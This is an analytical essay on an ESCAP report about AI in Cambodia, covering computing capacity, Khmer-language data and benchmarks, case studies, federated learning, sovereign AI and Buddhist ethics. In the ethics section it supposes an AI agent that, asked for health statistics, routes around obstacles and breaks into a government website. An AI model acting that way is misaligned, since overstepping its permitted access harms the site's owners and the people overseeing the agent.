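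Cambodian stallholders skipped the card terminal, but the country still works with card companies. One of the report's sources on KHQR is a news story about an agreement between the central bank and Visa. In September 2026 the bank's governor, Chea Serey, met Mastercard's regional managers to discuss fraud prevention and a Bakong app for tourists, according to AKP's *NBC, Mastercard Discuss Use of Bakong Tourists and Digital Payment Security* (2026).

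A payment code is a poor comparison for AI. The central bank supervises the banks and could get them to agree on one code, but no Cambodian authority has similar power over AI developers, most of whom are abroad. KHQR also becomes more useful to customers with each new shop that accepts it, whereas a farming chatbot doesn't improve for one farmer when her neighbour uses it, unless the developer learns from the neighbour's photographs.

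The most important difference is that mistakes are easier to notice in payments than in AI advice. A seller sees at once whether the money has arrived. A farmer who gets a wrong diagnosis of fungus from an AI adviser may not discover the mistake until the harvest fails, and even then he may blame the weather. People can therefore adopt a payment system by trying it, but somebody has to test an AI adviser before they rely on it.

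The comparison works better as a lesson about delivery. KHQR spread through phones that people already had, and an AI service can do the same by working inside a messaging app. Torquato Cruz and Srun also conclude that a common standard makes coordination easier. A modest example for AI would be getting hospitals to record laboratory results in one format so that a single tool could work in all of them.

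### Whether Cambodia can absorb the technology

Economists call the ability to adopt technology from elsewhere and use it well "absorptive capacity". Alissar Chaker, who heads the UN Development Programme's office in Cambodia, made a similar point in UNDP's *Launch of the 2025 Human Development Report in Cambodia* (2025), saying that AI's potential depends partly on access but "mostly on how societies deploy it". Cambodia does poorly on the report's measures of this capacity.

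| Measure | Cambodia | Year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development spending | 0.09% of GDP | 2022 | Government target: 1% by 2030 |
| Share of that spending paid by business | 19.4% | 2024 index | ASEAN average: about 43.8% |
| Researchers per million people | 30 | Not given | ASEAN average: about 1,240 (2018–2023) |
| University staff with doctorates | 3% | 2015–16 | Not given |
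| People with basic digital skills | About a third | 2024 publication | More than two-thirds have internet access |
| English proficiency | 111th of 116 countries | 2025 index | Not given |

Cambodia spends $9 of every $10,000 of its GDP on research, and businesses pay less than $2 of that. To reach the 2030 target, the share of GDP spent on research would have to grow by about 35 per cent every year from 2022. The government set up a National Research Fund in 2025, but Torquato Cruz and Srun say the main question now is how it operates and how effective it is. Cambodia has 30 researchers per million people, or somewhat more than 500 in total, compared with 1,863 per million in Thailand.

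The Royal University of Phnom Penh is coping with a shortage of lecturers by having its best master's graduates teach undergraduate AI courses alongside senior staff, and by bringing in company engineers part-time. Employers hire good students as early as their third year, so the university has moved the whole fourth year of some technology programmes to the evening. Participants in the consultations complained that many computer science degrees teach students to build websites and phone apps but neglect the mathematics behind AI. One industry leader said that new data scientists need six months to a year of mentoring before they can handle a problem nobody has defined for them.

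There are signs of improvement. The Institute of Technology of Cambodia offers doctorates in computer and data science, and CamTech, a private university, teaches AI from bachelor's level to doctorate. But a doctorate takes years, and people who earn one may then emigrate. In 2024 the telecommunications ministry also published a framework of eight digital skills that it wants citizens to have by 2035.

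The report describes AI as a "dual engine" that would make existing industries more efficient and create new digital products to sell. Cambodia's shortage of researchers and people with doctorates is a minor obstacle to the first aim but a serious one to the second. A rice mill can use a foreign forecasting tool without employing any researchers. A Cambodian company that wants to sell its own forecasting tool in Thailand needs people who can build one, and it will compete with firms that can hire from a much larger pool.

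Weak digital skills still affect ordinary use of AI, but less than they would have a few years ago. Somebody who can send a voice message can now ask an AI system a question without knowing how to use a spreadsheet. Judging the answer is harder, and a shopkeeper who has never handled digital accounts may not notice that a chatbot has counted the same invoice twice. Low skills may therefore be a bigger obstacle to catching AI's errors than to using it.

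### The national computing platform and foreign chips

MISTI runs a computing platform for Cambodian researchers. It has about 360 virtual processor cores, 3 terabytes of working memory and 200 terabytes of fast storage. Each server can hold up to ten graphics chips, which perform most AI computation. The chips available are NVIDIA's A40 and K80. Researchers apply through a website with a project proposal and a digital identity. The ministry says the platform can support several machine learning projects at once but needs more money to expand.

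The report names the types of graphics chip but gives no total number, so a reader can't work out the platform's capacity. The K80 came out in 2014, and NVIDIA's current software no longer supports it. The A40, from 2020, is still useful. It has 48 gigabytes of memory, and a chip needs enough memory to hold a model's parameters, the numbers the model learns in training, in order to run it.

One A40 can easily run a fairly small language model with 8 billion parameters, which fill 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Developers can shrink the model to about 4 gigabytes by storing each number less precisely, with some loss of quality. Training the same model from scratch by the standard method needs around 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, and would occupy ten A40s for years. Fine-tuning, in which a team adjusts a finished model with its own examples, takes more computing than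 running a model but less than training one from scratch. If the team trains only a small set of added parameters, one A40 is enough.

The platform therefore suits students and small projects that use or adapt existing models. It could not produce a modern general-purpose model, and export controls and suppliers' policies reportedly make it hard to buy better chips. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips, which already applied to China, to more countries, including Cambodia. It has revised its chip rules several times since.

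The report names neither the rule nor the suppliers concerned. It also treats legal restrictions and supplier caution as one obstacle, though they need different remedies. Cambodia has to obtain a licence or get the rule changed if American law blocks a sale, but a clear account of who will use the chips, and for what, might be enough to reassure a cautious supplier. Torquato Cruz and Srun mention "alternative procurement channels" as a way round the problem and specify that these must be legal. This matters because buying through an unlicensed middleman could make suppliers even more reluctant.

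The restriction does less harm to people who only want to use AI. A startup in Phnom Penh can send questions to a model in a foreign data centre and pay for each answer. Cambodia has several private data centres, but the report says they may struggle to make a profit because domestic demand is small. The government's National Data Centre is meant mainly to store official data securely. Cambodian researchers are less short of data centres than of modern chips, money to rent them and people who know how to use them.

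### Frugal and green AI

Torquato Cruz and Srun respond to these shortages by proposing frugal AI, which is designed for little money, weak hardware and poor connections. They suggest that Cambodians adapt small, openly available models with Khmer data and build tools that still work when the connection drops. They also recommend "green AI", which means measuring and reducing electricity use, water use and electronic waste from the start. The two ideas overlap because smaller models usually need less money, hardware, electricity and water.

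The case for this approach is good for many everyday tasks. By late 2026 a free model that fits on a laptop can summarise a document, translate between widely used languages, pull names and amounts out of a form, and answer questions about a text the user supplies. A much smaller image model, trained on a few thousand labelled photographs, can sort diseased leaves from healthy ones on a phone without an internet connection. A provincial clinic or a farmers' cooperative might want jobs like these done.

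Small models store fewer facts than large ones and fail more often on long tasks. They also tend to be worse at Khmer, since there is so little Khmer text to train on. The largest models now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a model running on one A40 can't replace them for this work. A ministry that wanted to rewrite its tax software would do better to rent a large model for a month than to use a small one.

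The report uses "frugal" both for tools that are cheap and easy to use and for models small enough to run on Cambodian machines. It describes the ChivCheat farming chatbot as frugal, but the chatbot is frugal only in the first sense, because it depends on Google's Gemini, a family of very large models that runs in Google's data centres. Using Gemini may be the right choice for a startup with little money, but it doesn't reduce the dependence on foreign companies that frugal AI is also supposed to address.

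Green AI raises a similar problem. The report notes that running popular models can use at least as much energy and water as training them, and that a data centre uses roughly two litres of water for each kilowatt-hour. Choosing a small model helps, but a small model on a server in Phnom Penh that sits idle most of the day could use more electricity per answer than a larger one in a busy, efficient data centre abroad. The report's best suggestion is that publicly funded AI projects disclose their energy use, water use and carbon emissions. Officials could then compare the options without assuming that the small or local one is cleaner.

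The report goes further and argues that green AI would let Cambodia "leapfrog the energy-intensive trap of data centers". But it also recommends a domestic AI cloud and a larger national computing platform, both of which need data centres. Cambodia could build a few efficient ones, but that would limit this stage of development rather than skip it.

### Ten areas of use

The report proposes uses of AI for each of the eight national research missions, and adds small firms and public services.

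| Area | What AI would do | Cambodian example given |
|---|---|---|
| Local food | Monitor crops by satellite, identify pests from photographs | ChivCheat, a chatbot for cashew farmers |
| Reliable energy | Forecast demand and solar output, predict faults | VP.Start, a maker of grid equipment |
| Education | Adapt lessons to each pupil, mark work, draft Khmer materials | TranslateKH, the government's translation tool |
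| Electronic and mechanical parts | Inspect parts by camera, predict breakdowns, run robots | AI Farm, a robotics firm |
| Cloud services | Offer computing and ready-made Khmer tools for rent | Private data centres |
| Electricity and safe water for all | Find leaks, predict equipment failures | None |
| Carbon neutrality | Detect illegal logging, improve climate forecasts | None; the case study is from Singapore |
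| Health | Read scans, predict outbreaks, schedule beds | CAMPRA, an antibiotic tool; a pilot in diabetes diagnosis |
| Small firms | Write advertisements, manage stock, handle loan applications | Boost Capital, a loan chatbot |
| Public services | Answer citizens' questions, analyse official data | DG SuperApp, a pilot by the telecommunications ministry |

Most of these uses are sensible, and companies or governments elsewhere already have many of them. But Torquato Cruz and Srun don't rank the ten areas or estimate what each would cost and bring in for Cambodia, so a finance official with money for two projects would get little help in choosing them. For nearly every area, they list expected benefits such as higher productivity and better services, without figures. One of the few numbers in the chapter, a 40 per cent cut in the energy used to cool data centres, comes from a 2016 blog post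 about Google's own buildings.

Many of the listed uses also depend on the stage that Cambodia is supposed to skip, which is a problem for the leapfrogging argument. Software can find leaks only where there are pipes and meters, and the report cites a 2022 finding that 30 per cent of rural Cambodians lacked even basic drinking water. A hospital needs digital records before AI can learn from them, and a school needs devices and an internet connection. In 2022 only 4.6 per cent of primary pupils used the internet for learning.

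AI seems most likely to let Cambodia skip a stage where phones or satellites already collect the information. A farmer can photograph a sick tree with a phone and no other equipment, and satellites can monitor a forest that has no sensors. Elsewhere, the slow work of laying pipes and keeping records comes first, and AI may then make them more useful.

### Four Cambodian cases

VP.Start is an example of the slow work. The company, founded in 2014, makes devices and software that let engineers at the state electricity company, Electricité du Cambodge, monitor and switch parts of the medium-voltage grid remotely. VP.Start's engineers, most of them Cambodian, fit the devices to existing lines, which is cheaper than replacing the lines. When a line fails, the operator can locate the fault on a screen instead of sending a crew to look for it.

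This equipment is in use, but it is not AI. In early 2025, VP.Start was still exploring AI that would predict demand and judge which equipment was likely to fail. This made sense only because the company's devices were already collecting data. According to the report, the existing equipment "significantly reduces outage times and operational costs", but the case study gives no figures. The electricity company could check the claim about outages by comparing their length on lines with and without the devices. The test for the AI would be whether it predicted the next day's demand more accurately than the operators already do.

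CAMPRA (CAMbodia Predictive Resistance Application) addresses the problem that doctors who suspect a serious bacterial infection often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory can identify which drugs will work. The patient may get worse if the bacteria resist an ordinary drug, but always choosing the most powerful one helps resistance spread to the drugs that doctors keep in reserve.

The Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology, Calmette Hospital in Phnom Penh and French researchers built CAMPRA to help with that choice. They trained it on the hospital's data to estimate the probability that the bacteria will resist each antibiotic. The doctor might see a 60 per cent chance of resistance to the usual drug and 10 per cent to an alternative, and prescribe the alternative until the laboratory result arrives.

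The team has developed a web application, but the report does not show that doctors routinely use it. The case study gives no accuracy figure or number of patients, and it reports no change in prescribing. The team could check the probabilities fairly easily using records that were not used to train the model. If the probabilities are accurate, about 60 per cent of the cases given a 60 per cent chance of resistance should turn out resistant. The team would then need to find out whether patients got an effective drug sooner and whether doctors used fewer reserve antibiotics.

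Even good results at Calmette might not carry over to a provincial clinic. A large hospital in the capital may see more patients whose earlier treatment has failed, and so more resistant infections. A model trained on its patients' data could overestimate resistance elsewhere and lead rural doctors to prescribe stronger drugs than their patients need. CAMPRA is still the most convincing argument of the four for local adaptation, because patterns of resistance differ from place to place and a foreign model would not reflect Cambodia's.

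ChivCheat is at an earlier stage. The startup began in February 2024 and is developing a chatbot for cashew farmers on Telegram, a messaging app popular in Cambodia. A farmer sends a photo, a voice message or a text in Khmer. Google's Gemini analyses it, and the chatbot replies with a likely diagnosis and treatment advice. The farmer doesn't need a new device or have to wait for an agricultural adviser to visit.

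One passage of the report describes the chatbot as already helping farmers, but the case study describes it as under development. The case study's source is a 2024 article by CGIAR, an international network of farm research centres, whose headline describes the chatbot as "on its way" to transforming Cambodian agriculture. The report doesn't give the number of users, the rate of correct diagnoses or any change in yields. A cheap first test would be for plant specialists to diagnose a few hundred trees in person and for the developers to check how often the chatbot agrees. The developers should count wrong answers that lead a farmer to buy a useless pesticide separately from harmless ones, because a farmer with little cash may not be able to afford a second treatment.

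Boost Capital is the furthest along as a business. Owners of small firms can apply for loans through its chatbot on messaging platforms they already use, and the company also teaches personal finance by chat. The only figure the report gives is that these lessons reached more than 50,000 students, which could mean anything from opening one message to finishing a course. The source listed for the case is the company's own website.

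The report describes the chatbot as AI-powered but does not explain what the AI does. A chatbot can ask for a name, an income and a loan amount in a fixed order without AI, but it probably needs AI to understand a question in colloquial Khmer or estimate whether someone will repay. Estimating repayment carries far more risk for the borrower than understanding questions. Torquato Cruz and Srun credit the company with helping entrepreneurs get the money they need to expand, but give no figures for loans approved, interest charged or debts unpaid. A quicker application helps a shopkeeper who would otherwise lose a day's trade at a bank branch, but whether the loan makes her business more productive depends on how she uses it and whether she can repay it.

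## Khmer-language data and sovereign AI

ChivCheat and Boost Capital both need software that understands Khmer as farmers and shopkeepers speak it. Khmer is a low-resource language, meaning there is little digital text or speech for AI to learn from. Torquato Cruz and Srun warn that AI tools therefore work badly in Khmer, misinterpret Cambodian culture and exclude people who speak only Khmer. They also fear "informational dependency", in which Cambodians rely on foreign sources of knowledge that may not fit their needs. They propose collecting much more Khmer data and building AI under national control.

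The best foreign models have since become good at Khmer. That makes the first worry less pressing but probably makes the second worse, because people rely more on a tool that works.

### Why a model does worse in Khmer

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, comparing the prediction with the actual text, and adjusting its parameters slightly. It can learn a word's usage well from a million sentences containing it, but not from twenty. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, so models do best in the languages most common there, such as English and Chinese, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) explain in *FineWeb2*.

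Some of what a language model learns in one language carries over to others. A model that has learned fractions from English pages can solve a Cambodian pupil's homework problem if it can interpret the question. It has less to draw on for subjects covered mainly in Khmer, such as the rhyme scheme of a Khmer verse form.

A further problem is that Khmer script can take many more tokens than English. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are short strings of characters chosen because they occur often. A common English word is usually one token. The word "Khmer" in its own script, ខ្មែរ, consists of five stored characters, one of them an invisible sign that puts the next consonant underneath the first. Each character takes up three bytes, so a tokenizer trained on almost no Khmer could split the word into as many as 15 tokens.

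Modern tokenizers do better than that, but they vary widely. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them and found that all needed more tokens for Khmer, Lao and Burmese than for English. The widest gap was in Lao, where GPT-5's tokenizer used nearly seven times as many tokens as in English and Gemini-3-Pro's used 2.3 times as many. AI companies usually charge by the token, so a Cambodian firm can pay more than an American one for the same answer and wait longer for it.

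Khmer writers also put spaces between phrases, not between words. Tokenizers can handle this, but it makes training data harder to prepare. Penedo and colleagues, for example, look for duplicate pages by comparing runs of five words, which requires a program that can tell where each word ends. *kmTenTen*, Sketch Engine's collection of Khmer web pages for linguists, needed such a program before anyone could search it by word. Conventions for dividing Khmer text into words are only weakly standardised, according to *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026), so two programs can count different numbers of words on the same page.

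### The 71-to-1 comparison

Torquato Cruz and Srun illustrate the shortage with FineWeb, a free collection of web text for training models. They write that it has about 2 gigabytes (GB) of low-quality Khmer text, much of it advertisements, compared with 141.7 GB of Indonesian.

The name is slightly wrong, because FineWeb contains only English. ESCAP's footnote cites its successor, FineWeb2, which covers more than 1,000 other languages. Penedo and colleagues give the size of FineWeb2 as 20 terabytes, while Hugging Face's catalogue entry *FineWeb2* (2025) gives roughly 8 terabytes of compressed text. Torquato Cruz and Srun don't specify which measure they are using.

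This affects the comparison because an Indonesian letter takes one byte and a Khmer character takes three. If the figures are for uncompressed text, 2 GB is about 670 million Khmer characters, and Indonesian has more than 200 times as many. Compression removes part of this difference, so if the figures are for compressed text, 71 to 1 is closer to the real gap.

The amount of Khmer text also varies by collection. Sailor2's *sea-commoncrawl*, another open collection, has at least 5.4 GB of Khmer in uncompressed files. At FineWeb2's average compression rate, this would shrink to about 2.2 GB, so the two collections may hold similar amounts. Even 5.4 GB is at most 1.8 billion characters, which is very little compared with the trillions of tokens used to train recent models.

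Population explains much of the gap. Indonesia has about 16 times as many people as Cambodia (285 million versus 18 million). Per person, there are roughly 500 bytes of text for Indonesia and 110 for Cambodia, so the ratio falls from 71 to about 4.5. These figures are rough because many Indonesians mainly speak another language at home and some Khmer speakers live in Thailand and Vietnam.

Internet access explains a little more. About 61 per cent of Cambodians were online in 2023, so even if every Indonesian had been online, the ratio per internet user would still be about 2.7. Much of the rest may be due to where Cambodians write. Web crawlers mostly can't read conversations on Facebook and Telegram, and FineWeb2 takes its text from web pages, so it leaves out official documents published as PDFs. A good deal of Khmer text may therefore exist but not reach the datasets developers use.

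The complaint about advertisements is plausible too. Penedo and colleagues filter out poor pages automatically, but they developed their filters on nine languages that did not include Khmer. The closest of the nine was probably Thai, which, like Khmer, is written without spaces between words.

### How well models handle Khmer in 2026

Two recent benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, include Khmer. Han and colleagues had professional translators translate existing tests into 12 Southeast Asian languages. They mostly report an average for eight low-resource languages, including Khmer, Malay and Javanese. The weaker models had particular trouble with Khmer, Lao and Burmese, so they probably do worse in Khmer than these averages suggest.

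| Model | Maths, % correct | Science, % correct | Reading questions, out of 100 | Translation error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 96.4 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 3.5 |
| SEA-LION-v4-27B | 83.8 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 6.1 |
| SEA-LION-v3-9B | 70.0 | 57.1 | 65.2 | 9.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.2 | 53.2 | 57.1 | 11.6 |

Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 99.2 per cent on the same maths problems in English, so it lost less than 3 points in the low-resource languages. Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, fell from 93.2 per cent to 36.2 per cent. Gemini-3-Flash, a slightly older Google model, scored above 92 per cent in maths in all 12 languages, including Khmer.

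SEA-LION is a family of open models that AI Singapore makes by training other developers' models further on Southeast Asian text. Torquato Cruz and Srun consider it especially relevant to Cambodia. (The name stands for "Southeast Asian Languages in One Network", not "Southeast Asian Large Language Models", as they write.) Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* explains that the team picked Google's Gemma partly for its vocabulary.

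Each SEA-LION model in the table was built from a Gemma model of the same size, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what the extra training adds. The third version beat Gemma 2 by almost 9 points in maths and 8 in reading. The fourth version did about as well as Gemma 3 on everything. Google may have put more Southeast Asian text into its newer model, which would leave less for AI Singapore to add. Regional training could still help with things these translated tests don't measure, such as local manners or slang.

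The second benchmark is a better test of Khmer itself. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 50 questions that a native speaker wrote in Khmer from the Cambodian school curriculum. One question is why the Tonle Sap lake changes size between the dry and rainy seasons. A program compared each answer with a large set of reference answers and checked it for essential keywords.

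Google's Gemini-4-argon scored 0.875, Anthropic's Claude-opus-5.5 scored 0.853 and OpenAI's GPT-6-sol scored 0.837. Two SEA-LION models with 9 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 0.349 and 0.280. Both were from SEA-LION's third version, and the researchers ran them in compressed form, so the gap reflects the models' size and age as well as their origin.

These scores are not percentages of correct answers, and small differences between them mean little. A native speaker compared the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The benchmark matched the speaker's choice 97 per cent of the time between a leading model and a small one, but only 60 per cent of the time between two leading models, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The same speaker also wrote the questions, but the gap between large and small models is too wide for this to explain.

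When Han and colleagues asked five models to copy an answer exactly from a passage, four still often failed in Khmer and Burmese, partly because they changed the script's own numerals into Western digits. A human reader would understand the converted numerals, but a program searching a land register for an exact match might miss the record. The models also tended to reason better in English than in the language of the question, so a developer in Phnom Penh can have the model reason in English and give only the answer in Khmer.

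Torquato Cruz and Srun write that AI Singapore is also building culturally relevant benchmarks, which they call "SEABELLS". AI Singapore's collection page, *SEA-LION v4*, lists evaluation datasets called SEA-HELM and SEA-BED but none called SEABELLS. They may have meant SEA-HELM, which tests language and cultural knowledge, but the report cites no source for the name. SEA-HELM rankings may also not reflect how well a model handles Khmer. Knowles (2025), in *AI Singapore & Alibaba unveil regional model for 1,200 languages*, reports that a new SEA-LION model led the ranking of open models under 200 billion parameters. The version of SEA-HELM published that year covered five languages and did not include Khmer, which AI Singapore has since added.

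### Ways to get more Khmer data

The report lists seven ways to collect more Khmer data, three of which use existing text. The cheapest is to collect text from Khmer news sites and blogs and filter out the advertisements, but the result is mostly formal writing on a few subjects, and its authors may own the copyright.

Scanning documents from the National Library and government archives would add text that no web crawler has found. The software that turns scans into text makes mistakes in Khmer, so people have to correct the results by hand. Many older PDFs that were created digitally use fonts from before Khmer had a standard computer encoding, and copying text out of them produces meaningless Latin letters.

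Companies could also share text they already hold, such as customers' messages to an online shop, after removing names. This may not be enough, because a message about a late delivery to the only pharmacy in a village still identifies the sender. Firms also have commercial secrets to protect, and the report mentions a culture of "data hoarding" among Cambodian organisations.

Two other methods use machines to produce the text. Developers could translate good English or Thai datasets into Khmer with TranslateKH, the telecommunications ministry's translation tool. This would help with general subjects such as chemistry. But a model trained on the output would pick up the tool's mistakes and the style of translated text, and it would learn nothing about Cambodia that wasn't in the foreign datasets.

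The other machine method is to have a large model write new Khmer text. Torquato Cruz and Srun warn that this text may be biased, poor or repetitive unless native speakers select it carefully, and later results from Loem and colleagues support this warning. Their program accepted 58 per cent of the short Khmer answers written by Gemma-4-31B, but when one of the researchers checked a sample of the accepted answers, only 52 per cent were correct, complete and properly spelled. That gives about 30 usable answers per 100, against 68 in Japanese. Qwen3-30B-A3B produced only 2 per 100 in Khmer. Stronger models would probably do better, but somebody who knows Khmer would still have to find the bad answers.

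The last two methods collect new material from people. Volunteers can write, transcribe or check Khmer text at competitions and hackathons, though their work varies in quality. Gathering colloquial Khmer from social media or recorded conversations would fill the largest gap, since most existing text is formal. But it would also raise the most serious privacy problems, and transcription is slow.

Digital Divide Data's *Khmer ASR Cultural Dataset (V2)* (2026) contains about 106 hours of Khmer speech on cultural topics from four women and four men, in clips of around eight seconds with matching text. Anyone can use the recordings to train speech recognition under an open licence. However, eight speakers can't represent every accent or age group in the country, and they spoke on set topics rather than in everyday conversation. UNESCO reports that the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology is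 also developing Khmer datasets.

Torquato Cruz and Srun don't rank the seven methods. Archives and everyday speech look like the best use of public money, because foreign developers can't easily get them. Web pages are already available to everyone, and machine-written text is getting cheaper and better without Cambodia's help. If the government publishes what it collects, the main beneficiaries may be Google and OpenAI, whose models would then improve in Khmer. Those improvements would help a farmer who wants a correct answer, but they wouldn't reduce informational dependency.

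### Training on records that stay where they are

Some of the most useful Cambodian data, such as hospital records, should never be published. Torquato Cruz and Srun suggest that the Cambodia Data Exchange (CamDX) could support federated learning, a way for several organisations to train one model without pooling their records. CamDX lets ministries and companies send data to each other securely without a central database. The Techo Startup Center runs it, using an Estonian design called X-Road.

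The antibiotic tool CAMPRA would be a natural candidate, since its training data came from a single hospital. Federated training with three hospitals would work like this:

1. A coordinator, perhaps the health ministry, sends each hospital the same copy of the model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records, which changes the model's parameters.
3. The hospitals send the changed parameters back and keep the records.
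4. The coordinator averages the parameters, giving more weight to hospitals with more records.
5. The coordinator sends out the averaged model, and the hospitals repeat the process until it stops improving.

Suppose the hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, and training moves one parameter to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. The new value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. The coordinator does the same for every other parameter.

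CamDX would only carry the messages between hospitals. Each hospital would also need digital records in a shared format, a computer able to train the model and someone to maintain it, and many provincial hospitals may have none of these. The method suits a small model like CAMPRA, but training a language model with 8 billion parameters would require sending about 16 GB in each direction every round, which is a lot for a system designed to exchange records.

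Torquato Cruz and Srun overstate the case when they write that federated learning minimises privacy risks. It removes the risk of one huge database leaking, but an attacker who sees a hospital's parameters can sometimes work out whether a particular patient was in the data, or even reconstruct parts of a record. Engineers can encrypt hospitals' updates so that the coordinator sees only their total, and add random noise to hide individuals, but the noise makes the model less accurate.

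Federated learning also doesn't stop a hospital from misusing its own records, or a careless or dishonest participant from spoiling the shared model with bad data. It doesn't give patients a right to refuse or anyone to complain to. The report presents CamDX as a way to put responsible data governance into practice while Cambodia completes its laws. CamDX could help with the engineering, but patients would still need the Personal Data Protection Law.

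### What a country controls when its AI is sovereign

Sovereign AI is AI whose data, computing and rules are under national control. The term is easier to use if it also covers models and separates the kinds of control, because a country can have one without the others.

| Part | What control would mean | Cambodia in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Deciding who may use Cambodians' data and where they keep it | CamDX works without a central database; the privacy law is a draft |
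| Computing | Having machines that no foreign company or government can switch off | A small national platform with imported chips |
| Models | Keeping a copy that nobody can withdraw, and being able to change it | Open foreign models are free to download; a Khmer model is in preparation |
| Rules | Deciding what AI may do in Cambodia and enforcing it | No general AI law |

The report proposes a national AI cloud, which would let ministries, universities and firms rent computing power located in Cambodia. This proposal would do the most to give Cambodia control over its data. A court could keep its case files in Phnom Penh under Cambodian law, and the service could keep running if an undersea cable broke. But if a foreign company ran the data centre, its home government might still be able to demand access to the data.

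The cloud would do much less to give Cambodia control over computing, because the country would still have to import the chips, and export controls already make the best ones hard to get. Owning chips gives some protection, since they keep working after a supplier stops selling them. But they age quickly, and a country that can't replace them slowly loses its computing capacity.

Using SEA-LION would also leave Cambodia dependent on foreign models. AI Singapore builds it on other companies' models, including Google's Gemma and, for the version Knowles describes, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A Cambodian ministry that chose that version would be using a Singaporean adaptation of a Chinese model, probably on American-designed chips. Torquato Cruz and Srun recommend regional partnerships to reduce dependency on outside platforms. Such partnerships might reduce it by giving Cambodia more partners to choose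 from, but they can't remove it.

Open models make dependence on foreign developers less dangerous. Once a ministry has downloaded a model, the developer can't take it back, raise the price or read the questions people ask. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.712 in a test by Loem and colleagues, well below the leading models but twice the score of the better SEA-LION model they tested. Gemma would fit on one of MISTI's A40 chips when compressed. A hospital could therefore use a foreign model in Khmer today without sending any records abroad.

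This doesn't solve informational dependency, because a foreign model reflects its developer's choices about what to answer wherever it runs. Those choices matter for some of Loem and colleagues' questions, such as what the word *Angkar* meant under the Khmer Rouge. A Cambodian model could draw on better local sources, but a government that controlled it could steer it away from awkward subjects. Publishing the sources and test results would help readers judge either kind of model.

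Hun Manet seems to use "sovereignty" to mean something looser than self-sufficiency. In his Shanghai speech, he called for both "digital sovereignty" and wider access to the most advanced AI models and computing power, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse. The two goals are compatible if sovereignty means being able to choose between suppliers and leave one that behaves badly. This is a more realistic aim for a country with so few researchers than building everything at home.

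Cambodia's April 2025 AI agreement with China will test that aim, because it covers both data centres and a Cambodian language model. Chinese help could give Cambodia computing power that it can't easily buy elsewhere and a model trained on far more Khmer. It would also make switching suppliers even more expensive.

How much control Cambodia gains therefore depends largely on the terms. It would have real control if it received the model's parameters and the Khmer training data, with the right to modify both and run the model on other equipment. If Cambodians could use the model only through the supplier's service, they would have less control over it than over a copy of Gemma on MISTI's servers.

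## Buddhist ethics as a basis for AI rules

Anyone who trains a Khmer model has to decide which values it should follow. Torquato Cruz and Srun want Cambodia to combine the UNESCO and ASEAN principles with the ethics of Theravada Buddhism, the main branch of Buddhism in Cambodia, Thailand, Laos, Myanmar and Sri Lanka. About 97 per cent of Cambodians called themselves Buddhist in the 2019 census.

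ESCAP's report favors Buddhist ethics partly for a practical reason, that hardly anyone in Cambodia pays attention to AI ethics. AI developers there said awareness was very low among both companies and the public. A programmer who has never opened a UNESCO document has probably heard monks talk about compassion since childhood, so a rule in those terms may be easier to accept and remember. This is plausible, but the report has no evidence that programmers behave differently when a rule is worded this way. COPAI could have given half its student teams the Buddhist wording and half a plain version, then compared how carefully they handled personal data.

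Some of the thinking comes from a small research centre at CamTech University. The university's *Center for Buddhist AI Ethics* dates the centre's founding to June 2023 and gives its aim as AI development guided by Buddhist ethics. Its leader, Chhem Kieth Rethy, is a medical doctor with PhDs in history and education and also a senior minister, according to CamTech University's *Rethy Chhem*. Torquato Cruz and Srun cite his 2024 essay on "compassionate AI". The forum that published the essay, the state council that Chhem chairs and CamTech itself are all on the list of COPAI participants. Torquato Cruz writes that senior monks who are also scholars took part in the session on Buddhism. The project therefore had expertise to draw on, but its chapter on Buddhism cites no scholar who disagrees with its reading of the tradition.

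### The argument from consciousness and intention

The central argument uses three terms from Pali, the language of the Theravada scriptures. *Viññāṇa* is consciousness, awareness of something through the senses or the mind. *Cetanā* is intention, the mental act of setting oneself to do something. *Kamma* (karma in Sanskrit) is intentional action, which has good or bad consequences for the person who acts. In one well-known discourse, the Buddha equates kamma with intention.

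With one unstated step added, the argument runs:

1. AI systems have no consciousness.
2. Without consciousness there is no intention.
3. The moral weight of an act comes from the intention behind it.
4. So an AI system bears no moral weight for what it does.
5. Somebody must bear the moral weight of whatever an AI system does.
6. So humans bear all of it.

Torquato Cruz and Srun don't state step 5, and their conclusion doesn't follow without it. Moral weight that one party doesn't bear need not fall on another. When an earthquake destroys a house, for example, the earthquake is not guilty, and usually nobody else is either.

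The link between intention and consciousness is the safest part of the argument, because it is close to a definition. The Abhidhamma, the part of the Theravada scriptures that analyses the mind, treats cetanā (intention) as a component of every moment of consciousness, so it can't occur without consciousness. But a machine can pursue a goal in a looser sense. If someone asks an AI agent to find health statistics, it makes a plan, and if it meets an obstacle, it tries another route. It can break into a government website this way even if it has no cetanā. The report's first chapter describes AI as increasingly "agentic", though its summary calls AI systems "technological tools".

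The claim that AI has no consciousness is probably right about today's systems, but the report states it with too much certainty. It presents the claim as core Buddhist doctrine without citing a scripture, and the scriptures don't discuss computers. They describe consciousness as arising under certain conditions, as when seeing requires an eye and a visible object. In the Theravada account, the consciousness that begins a new life also follows from an earlier life, and a programmer has no obvious way to supply that. But the scriptures also mention beings that come into existence without parents, so ordinary birth isn't a requirement. The Dalai Lama, who belongs to the Tibetan tradition, told scientists in conversations published in 1992 that he couldn't rule out a computer becoming the basis for a stream of consciousness. Scientists have no agreed test that would settle the question.

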